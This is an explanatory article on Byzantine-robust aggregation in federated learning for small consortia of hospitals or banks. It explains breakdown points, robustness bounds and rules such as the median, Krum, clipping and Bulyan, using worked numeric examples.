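# Robust aggregation and Byzantine tolerance in federated learning among a few institutions

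## What can one dishonest institution do to a jointly trained model?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. They exchange only numbers that describe how the model should change. Hospitals and banks are obvious users, because a good model often needs more cases than any one of them has. The total number of patients may be large, as Boutros notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026), but their records sit in many separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to combine. According to *DeepProtect Project*, a page from NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research, a single bank has too few examples to train an accurate fraud detector, and privacy rules make it difficult to merge its transactions with another bank's.

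Federated learning is vulnerable because whoever combines the contributions never sees the data behind them. A hospital that sends false numbers, whether through malice, a break-in or a software fault, changes the model that every other hospital gets back. Robust aggregation combines the contributions in a way that limits this harm. A training procedure is called Byzantine-tolerant if it still works when some of the parties send arbitrary values.

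### One round of federated averaging

A model, for this purpose, is a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the data. The standard way to do this jointly comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging for mobile phones. With institutions in place of phones, one round goes like this:

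1. The coordinator, a server that organises the training, sends the current model w to every participant.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own records, often for several passes, and ends up with its own version wᵢ.
3. The participant sends back its update, Δᵢ = wᵢ − w. (Some systems send wᵢ itself, which comes to the same thing, since the coordinator already has w.)
4. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to w, and starts the next round with the result.

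Researchers at the Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle plan to train a model jointly with other cancer centres to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would gain most from early radiation (Fred Hutch, 2026). They will settle on a model structure using their own patients and then send the model to the other centres. Each centre will train it on roughly 70% of its records, return the resulting parameters for merging, and later test the merged model on the remaining 30%.

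The coordinator can average with equal weights, where each of n participants counts for 1/n, or with data weights, where a participant that holds mᵢ records counts for pᵢ, its share of all the records in the federation. McMahan and colleagues used data weights because, if every participant takes just one training step per round using all its records, the weighted average is exactly the step that a single pooled dataset would have produced. After many local steps that equality no longer holds, and averaging could in principle give a terrible model. They tested this by averaging two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full dataset than either network alone. This is why everyone goes back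 to a common model in step 1.

The 2016 paper lists participants that send corrupted updates among the problems of a real deployment, and leaves them out of scope.

### How small real federations are

In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues named two settings that had begun to diverge. Cross-device federated learning runs on phones and similar devices, up to ten billion of them. The coordinator picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round but cannot address a specific device, and most devices take part only once. Cross-silo federated learning joins organisations, typically 2 to 100. The coordinator can identify each one, they are almost always online, and the same ones can take part in every round.

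A hundred participants is a high figure for the cross-silo setting. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022), the best-known test collection for this setting, contains seven public medical datasets, none with more than six participants. It splits each dataset along lines already present in the data rather than artificially.

| Dataset | Task | Participants | What a participant is | Largest participant's share of the examples |
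|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 | find tumours on breast tissue slides | 2 | hospital | about 60% |
| LIDC-IDRI | outline lung nodules in CT scans | 4 | scanner manufacturer | 66% |
| IXI | outline the brain in MRI scans | 3 | hospital | 55% |
| TCGA-BRCA | predict survival with breast cancer | 6 | geographic region | 29% |
| KiTS2019 | outline kidneys and tumours in CT scans | 6 | hospital or group of hospitals | 31% |
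| ISIC2019 | classify skin lesions | 6 | hospital | 53% |
| Heart Disease | predict heart disease | 4 | hospital | 41% |

Some of these "institutions" are stand-ins, such as the four scanner makers. The kidney data came from 79 hospitals, but Ogier du Terrail and colleagues dropped every hospital with fewer than ten training scans, which left six participants. The last column matters as much as the number of participants, because in four of the seven datasets one participant holds more than half of the data.

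Working federations look much the same. The Cancer AI Alliance has four cancer centres and is testing its platform on eight projects. The US National Cancer Institute began with a pilot of three participants, including itself, and its *Federated Learning* page lists four centres it funds in 2026. Banks are at an earlier stage. NICT began a fraud-detection trial with five Japanese banks in 2020. J.P. Morgan reports a proof of concept with three banks, including its own blockchain unit. The payments network Swift (2025) ran anti-fraud experiments with 13 institutions. One experiment used federated learning, with at most 13 participants, and trained on artificial transactions. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. They report that adoption in general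 remains limited, and their interviewees described trust between member organisations as one of the obstacles.

### Five hospitals and one false update

Take five hospitals and a model with a single parameter. In some round the four honest hospitals send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. They differ because their patients differ. The average of the four is 1.1, and that is how far the parameter ought to move. The fifth hospital sends 10. With equal weights the coordinator computes

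(0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.5 + 10) / 5 = 2.88

and the parameter moves more than two and a half times as far as it should.

The fifth hospital can make the average any value it chooses. The four honest updates add up to 4.4, so if the fifth hospital sends x, the average is (4.4 + x)/5. To get an average of t, it sends 5t − 4.4. If it sends −4.4, the average is zero and training stalls, which the others might well blame on a badly designed model. If it sends −9.9, the average is −1.1 and the parameter moves backwards by as much as it should have moved forwards.

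Real models have thousands or millions of parameters, but each one is averaged separately, so the same arithmetic applies to all of them at once. One participant can therefore replace the shared model with any other, including one that reads most scans correctly but misses one kind of tumour.

When updates are weighted by the amount of data behind them, a large institution can do the same damage as a small one with a much less conspicuous update. Suppose four honest hospitals with equal amounts of data send updates that average 1.1, and a fifth wants to bring the overall average to −1.1. If the fifth holds 2% of the records, it must send −108.9, which any sanity check would catch. If it holds half of them, −3.3 is enough. The coordinator cannot count records it never sees, so unless the consortium checks the record counts, each hospital's weight depends on a figure the hospital itself supplies.

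These problems are worse when there are few participants. If 999 honest phones have an average update of 1.1 and one more phone sends 10, the average rises to only about 1.11. An operator that rejects any update larger than 10 therefore has little to fear from a single dishonest phone. Under the same cap, one dishonest hospital in a group of five can raise the average from 1.1 to 2.88. The phone operator can also discard a hundred suspicious updates and still have 900 left, whereas a federation of five that discards one loses a fifth of its members, and perhaps more than half of its data.

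### Byzantine participants

A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, in any round and for any reason. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for testing defences, lists hardware and software failures, corrupted local data and malicious intent among the causes. The number of Byzantine participants is written f, so the example has n = 5 and f = 1.

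The name comes from a story that the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors, and a traitor may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. The problem behind the story came out of a NASA-sponsored project on computers that keep working when some of their parts fail. (The generals were Albanian at first. A colleague suggested Byzantine, to avoid giving offence.)

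Federated learning borrowed the term "Byzantine" from the Byzantine generals problem, but the problem it faces is different. The loyal generals must agree on the same plan. In a federation with a coordinator, each participant sends one update to the coordinator, so no participant can send conflicting updates to different members. That update may still be false, and the classical protocols don't guard against this because a general who sends the same wrong number to everyone passes their checks.

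The broadest form of misbehaviour is sending an arbitrary update, like the 10 in the example. The participant need not train anything. It can reverse the sign of its honest update or replace it with random noise. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tests both on the FLamby data.

Data poisoning is a narrower attack, in which the participant runs the agreed software faithfully on records it has tampered with, for instance by swapping the labels "disease" and "no disease". Its update must be one that training on some dataset could produce, which often rules out anything as crude as 10. But an inspector who examines the software will find nothing wrong with it.

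An honest mistake can produce the same update as an attack. Malkani mentions miscalibrated imaging equipment and mistakes in mapping labels from one coding scheme to another. If one hospital's scanner feed marks diseased scans 0 and healthy ones 1, while the other four hospitals do the reverse, that hospital sends exactly what a label-swapping attacker with the same scans would send. A coordinator that sees only the update cannot tell the two apart. The difference shows later, when someone contacts the hospital and it fixes the feed.

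The Byzantine model assumes nothing about motive, so it covers errors and intrusions as well as sabotage. An aggregation rule that withstands f arbitrary updates also withstands f updates from poisoned datasets or miscoded scanners. This is the best answer to the objection that reputable institutions do not sabotage each other. Sabotage by a named partner under contract is hard to imagine in most hospital consortia, but it is easy to imagine a miscoded data feed, or an intruder on one hospital's server who gains that hospital's full influence over the model.

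### The adversary and the goal

Researchers usually assume a very strong opponent. All the Byzantine participants work together, know the coordinator's rule for combining updates, and see every honest update before choosing their own. The stronger attacks in the library by González and colleagues work this way, trying a range of attack strengths and keeping the one that moves the combined result furthest from the honest average. To simulate a coalition, the program can send several copies of the same false update. Copies are a real problem in a small federation, because two identical updates out of five look like agreement, while the updates from three honest hospitals with different patients look scattered.

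A hospital would not normally see the updates the others send, but under plain averaging it can work out their sum. The fifth hospital knows that it sent 10 and learns from the next model that the average was 2.88, so the honest updates must sum to 5 × 2.88 − 10 = 4.4. It learns this a round late, but if honest updates change slowly, last round's sum is accurate enough to plan an attack. The main reason to assume an attacker who sees everything is practical. A guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who sees less, so nobody has to guess in advance what an intruder will know.

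On one point the usual assumption is generous to the defence: the coordinator itself is honest and combines the updates as agreed.

The defence aims to produce a model that serves the honest participants well, ideally as well as the one they would have trained by themselves. In the example, that means a result near 1.1. The coordinator does not have to identify the hospital that lied, but fewer than half of the participants must be Byzantine. No rule that relies only on the updates can avoid this limit.

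Even a perfect defence cannot recover the honest data that the Byzantine participant might have contributed. In the skin-lesion dataset, one centre holds 53% of the images, so a federation that ignores that centre completely will probably train a worse model. Malkani therefore compares each attacked training run with a run in which the attacker is absent, so that the missing data do not count as damage from the attack.

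## How many malicious participants can any rule survive?

With a plain average, one dishonest hospital out of five can move the shared parameter to any value it likes. The coordinator can limit this by taking the median instead, which is the middle value when the updates are sorted. If the four honest hospitals still send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, the median is 1.1 whether the fifth sends 10 or a million. If the fifth sends minus a million, the median is 1.0. Whatever it sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1.

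If the hospital that sent 1.5 also turns dishonest, the three remaining honest updates are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. Together, the two attackers can move the median as low as 0.8 or as high as 1.1, but no further. Three attackers would be a majority of the five hospitals and could set the median to any value they chose.

### The breakdown point

In statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of bad values that can push it arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced the term in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). He was mainly interested in small errors, and he approximated the effect of slight contamination with a straight line. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled that he wanted some indication of how far from clean data this approximation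 was still useful. The simplest he could think of was the distance to the nearest point where the estimate becomes infinite.

Hampel's definition concerns very large samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber published a version for a finite number of values, which is the one a federation needs. If an adversary must replace at least k of the n values to push the estimate arbitrarily far, the breakdown point is k/n.

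For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n. For the median, k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, which gives 3/5 for five values and 2/4 for four. Because k is the number of attackers that can destroy the estimate, the median of five values survives two attackers, not three.

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves that the median has the highest possible breakdown point among rules that shift with their inputs, meaning that if every hospital adds 3 to its update, the result also rises by 3. Without that condition, a high breakdown point is easy to achieve and may be worthless. A coordinator that ignores the updates and always returns zero never breaks down. Neither does one that averages the updates and limits the result to between -2 and 2, although a single attacker can hold the result at either limit indefinitely.

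### Why half is too many

No rule of any kind can cope once half the participants are Byzantine, if it has only their messages to go on. Take four hospitals, where A and B send 1 while C and D send 101. There are two possible worlds:

1. A and B are honest, so the right answer is 1. C and D are lying.
2. C and D are honest, so the right answer is 101. A and B are lying.

The coordinator receives the same four numbers in both worlds, so a fixed rule must give the same answer in both, and that answer is at least 50 away from the truth in one of them. The attackers can make this error as large as they like by sending a more extreme number. If they had sent 1,000,001, it would be at least half a million.

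The construction works whenever at least half of the participants are malicious (f ≥ n/2), because a second group as large as the honest one can then send updates that are equally consistent with each other but point in a different direction. With three attackers among five hospitals, the honest pair could be A and B or C and D, and E is dishonest in both cases.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove the result for two participants, one of them Byzantine, and note that the argument extends to more. They allow the rule an error of up to ε, however large ε is. The Byzantine participant behaves exactly like an honest one whose best model is more than 2ε away from the other participant's, so no single output can be within ε of both models.

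The malicious participant in this proof imitates an honest one throughout training, so further rounds don't help identify it. A hospital could do this by running the agreed software on invented patient records, so data poisoning alone is enough to make the problem unsolvable.

Choosing an answer at random doesn't avoid the problem. The coordinator receives the same messages in both worlds, so if it answers close to 1 with probability p, it answers close to 101 with probability at most 1 − p. It therefore fails at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

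The two groups must look equally plausible. Davies and Gather give an example with six values: 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and the same three shifted by a large amount λ. As λ grows, the median breaks down. If the shifted group contains 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the groups no longer match, and one can write an artificial rule that tells them apart and does not break down. Attackers who can see the honest updates will copy the pattern exactly.

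Information from outside the messages would help, such as a small trusted dataset or the certainty that one particular hospital is honest. The argument also depends on the coordinator being honest. Liu and colleagues' results still hold without a trusted coordinator if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

The median survives when fewer than half of the participants are malicious, because the middle value then always lies within the range of the honest values. The largest number of attackers that any rule can survive among n participants is therefore the largest whole number below n/2.

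### Measuring the error

The breakdown point separates finite errors from unlimited ones, and a consortium will also want to know how large the finite error can be. The usual measure comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. They call an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summing over every i in S,

for all possible updates x₁, …, xₙ and for every group S of n − f participants. The symbols have these meanings:

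- x₁, …, xₙ are the updates that the coordinator receives, true and false alike. Each is a vector with one entry per model parameter.
- F(x₁, …, xₙ) is the single update that the rule returns.
- f is the number of Byzantine participants. Here the rule's setting matches the true number.
- S is a group of participants who could be the honest ones, |S| is its size, n − f, and x̄_S is the average of its updates.
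- ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line length, so the left-hand side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average.
- The sum divided by |S| is the spread of the honest updates, their average squared distance from their own average.
- κ (kappa) is the robustness coefficient. It may depend on n and f but not on the updates.

The coordinator does not know who is Byzantine, as Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) point out in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, so the inequality has to hold for every S. In the example, the updates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 10, and their median is 1.1. If the 10 is false, the honest average is 1.1 and the error is zero. If instead the 0.8 is false and the 10 comes from an honest hospital with very unusual patients, the honest average is 3.4 and the median misses it by 2.3. The squared error is then 5.29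 and the spread of the four honest updates is 14.56, a ratio of 0.36. The median's κ for five participants and one attacker is therefore at least 0.36.

A rule that satisfies the inequality for one κ satisfies it for every larger one, so a published coefficient may be higher than necessary. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, avoid this by taking the largest ratio of error to spread over all updates and all groups S. They find that several coefficients earlier researchers considered tight are too high.

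This measure also rules out a coordinator that always returns zero. When the honest updates are all very close to 5, their spread is almost zero but the error is about 25, so no finite κ works. The plain average also has no finite κ when f is at least 1.

### The smallest error any rule can guarantee

Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule. The proof again compares two scenarios. In both, four hospitals send 0 and a fifth sends 1, but the attacker is the fifth hospital in one scenario and one of the other four in the second.

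1. Suppose the hospital that sent 1 is lying. The honest updates are all 0 and their spread is zero, so the inequality allows no error at all and the rule must return 0.
2. Suppose instead that it is honest and one of the hospitals that sent 0 is lying. The honest updates are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 1/4 and their spread is 3/16.
3. The messages are the same in both worlds, so the rule still returns 0. In the second world its squared error is 1/16, which is a third of the spread. Hence κ is at least 1/3.

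In general, n − f participants send 0 and f send 1. In the second world, the honest average is f/(n − f), the squared error of returning 0 is f²/(n − f)², and the spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The ratio of error to spread is therefore f/(n − 2f). If f is n/2 or more, the honest participants in the second world all send 1, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, which gives the one-half limit again.

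In the second world, the attacker sends the same ordinary update as three honest hospitals. The harm comes from the defence, which has to treat the one unusual hospital as a possible attacker and so loses the information in its update. A children's hospital in a group of general hospitals might be in this position every round. An attacker doesn't need to do anything visible to cause this, because the coordinator has to guard against the possibility of a false update.

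### Federations of two to ten

The table gives the largest number of attackers any rule can survive, and the lower bound on κ for each number of attackers up to that maximum. A dash means no rule works.

| Participants n | Largest f | Bound, f = 1 | Bound, f = 2 | Bound, f = 3 | Bound, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | – | – | – |
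| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 | – | – |
| 6 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | – | – |
| 7 | 3 | 1/5 | 2/3 | 3 | – |
| 8 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/2 | – |
| 9 | 4 | 1/7 | 2/5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 2 |

These are floors, and many well-known rules have larger coefficients.

Two participants can't tolerate any attackers, because one is already half. No defence that relies on updates alone could therefore protect the two hospitals in FLamby's breast-tissue dataset. Three participants can tolerate one attacker. Adding a fourth doesn't raise that number, since two out of four would again be half, but it cuts the bound from 1 to 1/2. Whenever an odd-sized federation gains one member, the largest f it can tolerate stays the same and the bound for that f halves.

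A fifth hospital lets a consortium guard against two attackers instead of one, but doing so raises the bound for five hospitals sixfold, from 1/3 to 2. With ten participants, going from one attacker to four multiplies the bound by sixteen. Hampel's rule of thumb was that his straight-line approximation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point. For a breakdown point of one half, that is an eighth of the data, so a federation needs at least eight members for a single attacker's share to be that small.

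Because the number of attackers a group can tolerate is rounded down to a whole number, a single absence can also reduce it by one. If one of three banks is offline for a round, the remaining two have no protection in that round. If one of five is offline, the group can tolerate one attacker instead of two.

The analysis so far gives every institution equal weight. If a consortium instead weights institutions by their number of records, the two-worlds argument applies to shares of the data, and no rule can survive even one dishonest member that holds half the records. Members that large are common in the FLamby datasets.

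### When a survivable attack is still too costly

A rule that does not break down may still return a poor update. κ multiplies a squared distance, so its square root gives the error in units of the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. With three participants, one of them malicious, the lower bound on κ is 1, so any rule can be off by one unit. With five participants, two of them malicious, any rule can be off by about 1.4 units.

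When the honest participants outnumber the attackers by just one, there are f + 1 honest updates, and none of them can be more than √f units from their average. The bound on κ in this case is f, so the error it permits is also √f units. The best possible guarantee is therefore no tighter than that of a coordinator who somehow always used only one honest hospital's update, even the least typical one.

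How much κ matters depends on how different the honest hospitals are. If their updates are nearly identical, even a κ of 4 does little harm. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that if they differ a great deal, a small κ may not be enough, and the limit on malicious participants can fall below one half.

More training does not remove the error. *Fixing by Mixing* includes a theorem about a simple form of training in which each participant sends one gradient per round. The gradient is the direction and steepness of the change in the participant's loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data. At an ideal stopping point, the honest participants' average gradient would be zero. The theorem shows that its squared length ends up at no more than 4κG², where G² is the largest spread the honest gradients ever reach, plus a second term. Only the second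 term shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

A hospital could instead leave the federation and train alone. Its training stops where its own gradient is zero, and the definition of G² then bounds the squared honest average gradient by (n − f − 1)G². With one attacker among three hospitals, the bound for training alone is G², while the bound for the federation is 4G² even with the best possible κ. With one attacker among four hospitals, both bounds are 2G². With one among five, the federation has the smaller bound, at 1.3G² compared with 3G² for training alone. For its bound to be smaller, the federation needs at least seven members against two attackers and nine against three.

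These are worst-case limits, and the factor of 4 may be loose, so a federation of three could easily do better than its members would alone. They also concern how well the model fits all honest hospitals' data combined, whereas a hospital deciding whether to join may care mostly about its own patients. But the theorem does not guarantee that a consortium of three or four will gain from robust aggregation under attack.

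## How do the main rules work, and which still work with few participants?

The lower bounds on κ describe the best possible rule, but a consortium has to choose an existing one. Most published rules either discard unusual updates or reduce their influence on the result. The five hospitals are again the test case. Four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1, and the fifth sends 10. The coordinator sets every rule to withstand one attacker, which is also the true number, so f stands for both the assumed and the actual number of attackers.

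### One parameter at a time: the median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies two rules that treat each model parameter separately. One, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each parameter, which is 1.1 in the example.

To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinator drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. Here it drops 0.8 and 10 and gets (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.5)/3 = 1.2. The coordinator has to drop the honest 0.8 too because it cannot know in advance whether an attacker will submit a value that is too high or too low.

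*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that any false value that survives the trimming lies between two honest ones. If a false value is above every honest one, only other false values can be above it, so it is among the f largest and the coordinator drops it. The same argument applies to a false value below every honest one.

### The geometric median

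The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates, Σ‖z − xᵢ‖. Every participant pulls equally hard on the result, whereas in a plain average a participant's pull grows with its distance from the result. An attacker who submits an update at a million therefore pulls no harder on the geometric median than one who submits an update at 10.

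No simple formula gives z, so coordinators estimate it iteratively, usually by Weiszfeld's method. They start from a guess, average the updates, weighting each by one over its distance from the guess, and repeat with the result as the new guess. If the first guess is the plain average, 2.88, the first step gives 1.65, the second gives 1.38, and later steps converge to 1.1.

With one parameter and an odd number of participants, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With more parameters, it can differ sharply from the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three honest hospitals train a model with three parameters and send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change, even though every hospital sent a nonzero update. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average.

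### Krum and its relatives

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed returning one of the received updates unchanged. They show that two attackers can defeat one obvious way of choosing it, which is to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends 97.1, and the other sends 25. The average of all five updates is then 25. An update equal to the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the coordinator adopts 25.

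Their own rule avoids this by ignoring distant updates. They called it Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. It has three steps:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

With five hospitals and one attacker, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 1.0 are 1.1 and 0.8, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The scores of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 are 0.13, 0.10 and 0.41, and the score of 10 is about 151. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

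Krum's drawback is that the model learns from only one hospital per round. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores, and Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners clearly prefer it. A common choice is m = n − f. In the example, averaging the four lowest-scoring updates gives 1.1, which is the average of the honest updates.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered checking every possible group of n − f updates and choosing the most compact one. They rejected the idea because the number of groups grows very quickly with n. This is a rare case in which having few members helps, because a small federation can check every group. Ten participants with four attackers give only 210 groups, and five participants with one attacker give five. In the example, this rule, called minimum diameter averaging, chooses the honest group, whose average is again 1.1.

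### Clipping

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduced centered clipping, which keeps every participant but limits how much each can change the result. The coordinator computes each update's difference from a reference point v, typically the result of the previous round. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, then adds the average of the differences to v.

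Let v be 1.0 and τ be 0.5. The five differences are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 9. The coordinator cuts the last one to 0.5, so the average is 0.18 and the result is 1.18. If it repeats the step from each new point, the result settles at 1.225.

No participant can move the result by more than τ/n in one step, which is 0.1 here. However, clipping changes only the length of an update (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024, *FedSECA*), so a false update still pushes the result in the wrong direction. The radius also has to suit the size of the updates. In the 2020 experiments, accuracy was very stable across radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, but for the hospital data, Malkani's selection procedure gave a radius of 0.03 for heart disease and breast cancer and 1 for skin lesions.

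Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) set the limit automatically in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*. Before another rule combines the updates, the coordinator ranks them by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next longest, where k is 2f(n − f)/n, rounded down. With one attacker, k is always 1. In the example, the 10 becomes 1.5. The median stays at 1.1 and the trimmed mean at 1.2, while the plain average falls from 2.88 to 1.18.

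The 2025 paper also proves that clipping to a fixed length removes the robustness guarantee of any aggregation rule applied afterward. Suppose the limit is 2 and every honest hospital sends 5. The coordinator cuts all of them to 2 and gets the wrong answer, even though the honest hospitals agree. Adaptive clipping leaves the 5s unchanged and adds at most 2f/(n − 2f) to the robustness coefficient κ, or 2/3 in the example. In tests with 15 participants on handwritten digits, the best fixed limit rose from 2 to 20 when the participants' data differed more. Adaptive clipping did at least as well as the best fixed limit in every setting.

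### Bucketing, mixing and Bulyan

Other methods try to make the honest updates more alike before aggregation, so that a false one stands out. For example, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), the coordinator shuffles the participants into buckets of size s, averages the updates in each bucket, and passes the averages to a rule such as the median.

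One false update distorts the average of its whole bucket, and in a small federation that bucket holds a large share of the updates. Pairing up the five hospitals gives three buckets, one of which holds a single hospital. If the buckets are {0.8, 10}, {1.0, 1.5} and {1.1}, their averages are 5.4, 1.25 and 1.1, and the median is 1.25. Across the fifteen ways to form the buckets, the median ranges from 1.0 to 1.5. Bucketing also raises the attacker's share of the inputs from one in five to one in three. Allouah and colleagues add that bucketing makes the honest inputs more alike only on average over the shuffles. Some rounds get no benefit, and an attacker has its best opportunities in those rounds.

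They propose nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which is not random. The coordinator replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself. The nearest four updates to each honest update are the four honest ones, so each honest update becomes 1.1. The false update's nearest four are 10, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0, so it becomes 3.4. The next rule receives 1.1 four times and 3.4 once, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 1.1.

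Bulyan addresses a different weakness, which Krum has in large models because Krum measures only the total distance between updates. In a model with a million parameters, an update that is off by 1 in a single parameter is as far away as one that is off by 0.001 in every parameter. An attacker can therefore hide a large change to one parameter in an update that is close overall. Bulyan first uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, as Malkani describes it, and then drops 2f extreme values of each parameter before averaging the rest. With seven participants and one attacker, it selects five updates, drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter, and averages the remaining three. The five hospitals are too few to use Bulyan.

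### The rules side by side

The table shows each rule's result when the false update is 10 and when it is a less conspicuous 0.6. The honest updates average 1.1 in both cases.

| Rule | Fifth hospital sends 10 | Fifth hospital sends 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.88 | 1.00 |
| Median (also the geometric median) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Krum with two neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
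| Multi-Krum, averaging four | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Centered clipping, one step from 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive clipping, then median | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Mixing, then median | 1.10 | 0.88 |

Every robust rule does far better than the plain average when the false update is 10, but none does better when it is 0.6. Multi-Krum and mixing followed by the median do worse, because 0.6 is closer to the other honest updates than the honest 1.5 is. Multi-Krum therefore drops 1.5 and keeps 0.6, which gives the average of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. Mixing followed by the median gives the same result.

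### How many participants each rule needs

Every rule needs n to be at least 2f + 1, and some need considerably more. The last three columns give the smallest federation that meets each condition.

| Rule | Condition | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, trimmed mean, centered clipping | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
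| Krum and Multi-Krum, later versions | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Krum, 2017 version | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Bucketing in pairs | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |

With buckets of size s, n/s must exceed 2f, because in the worst case each attacker lands in a different bucket. A federation of ten can use Bulyan against one attacker but not two. The FLamby federations have at most six members, too few to use Bulyan against even one attacker.

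The two entries for Krum differ because they describe slightly different formulas. The 2017 version counts each update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Up to f of these may be attackers, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues divides by that number, so it must be at least 1, which means n must be at least 2f + 3. They left open whether fewer participants would be enough. Allouah and colleagues and Bareilles and colleagues count the n − f nearest updates including the update itself, which is one more neighbour than in the 2017 version. Any such set includes at least n − 2f honest updates, so their proofs hold for every n above 2f.

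The extra neighbour matters when two of five hospitals are attackers. The 2017 score then uses only one neighbour. If both attackers send 50, each has a neighbour at distance zero and a score of zero, so Krum returns 50. The later score uses two neighbours. Each attacker's second neighbour is an honest hospital almost 49 away, which makes the attackers' scores very large.

The extra neighbour can change the result even when both versions are safe. In the original example, with one attacker sending 10, the later version returns 1.1 instead of 1.0. A consortium of four that wants to use Krum should therefore check which formula its software uses. Malkani rules out Krum for the four heart-disease hospitals because of the 2017 condition, but the later version has a proven guarantee for four participants and one attacker.

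Even when the 2017 condition is met, the theorem applies only if honest participants draw their data from the same source and their gradients are not too noisy. For n = 5 and f = 1, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be less than about 24% of the true gradient's length. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches a good model, so at some point the noise exceeds this limit.

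The 2017 analysis did not cover Multi-Krum with m = n − f. It covered a version that runs Krum m times, removing the winner each time, and it required n − m to exceed 2f + 2, but n − m is only f when m = n − f. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a guarantee for a slightly adapted Multi-Krum whenever f is below n/2, but measured the error against the largest distance between two honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first bound on κ.

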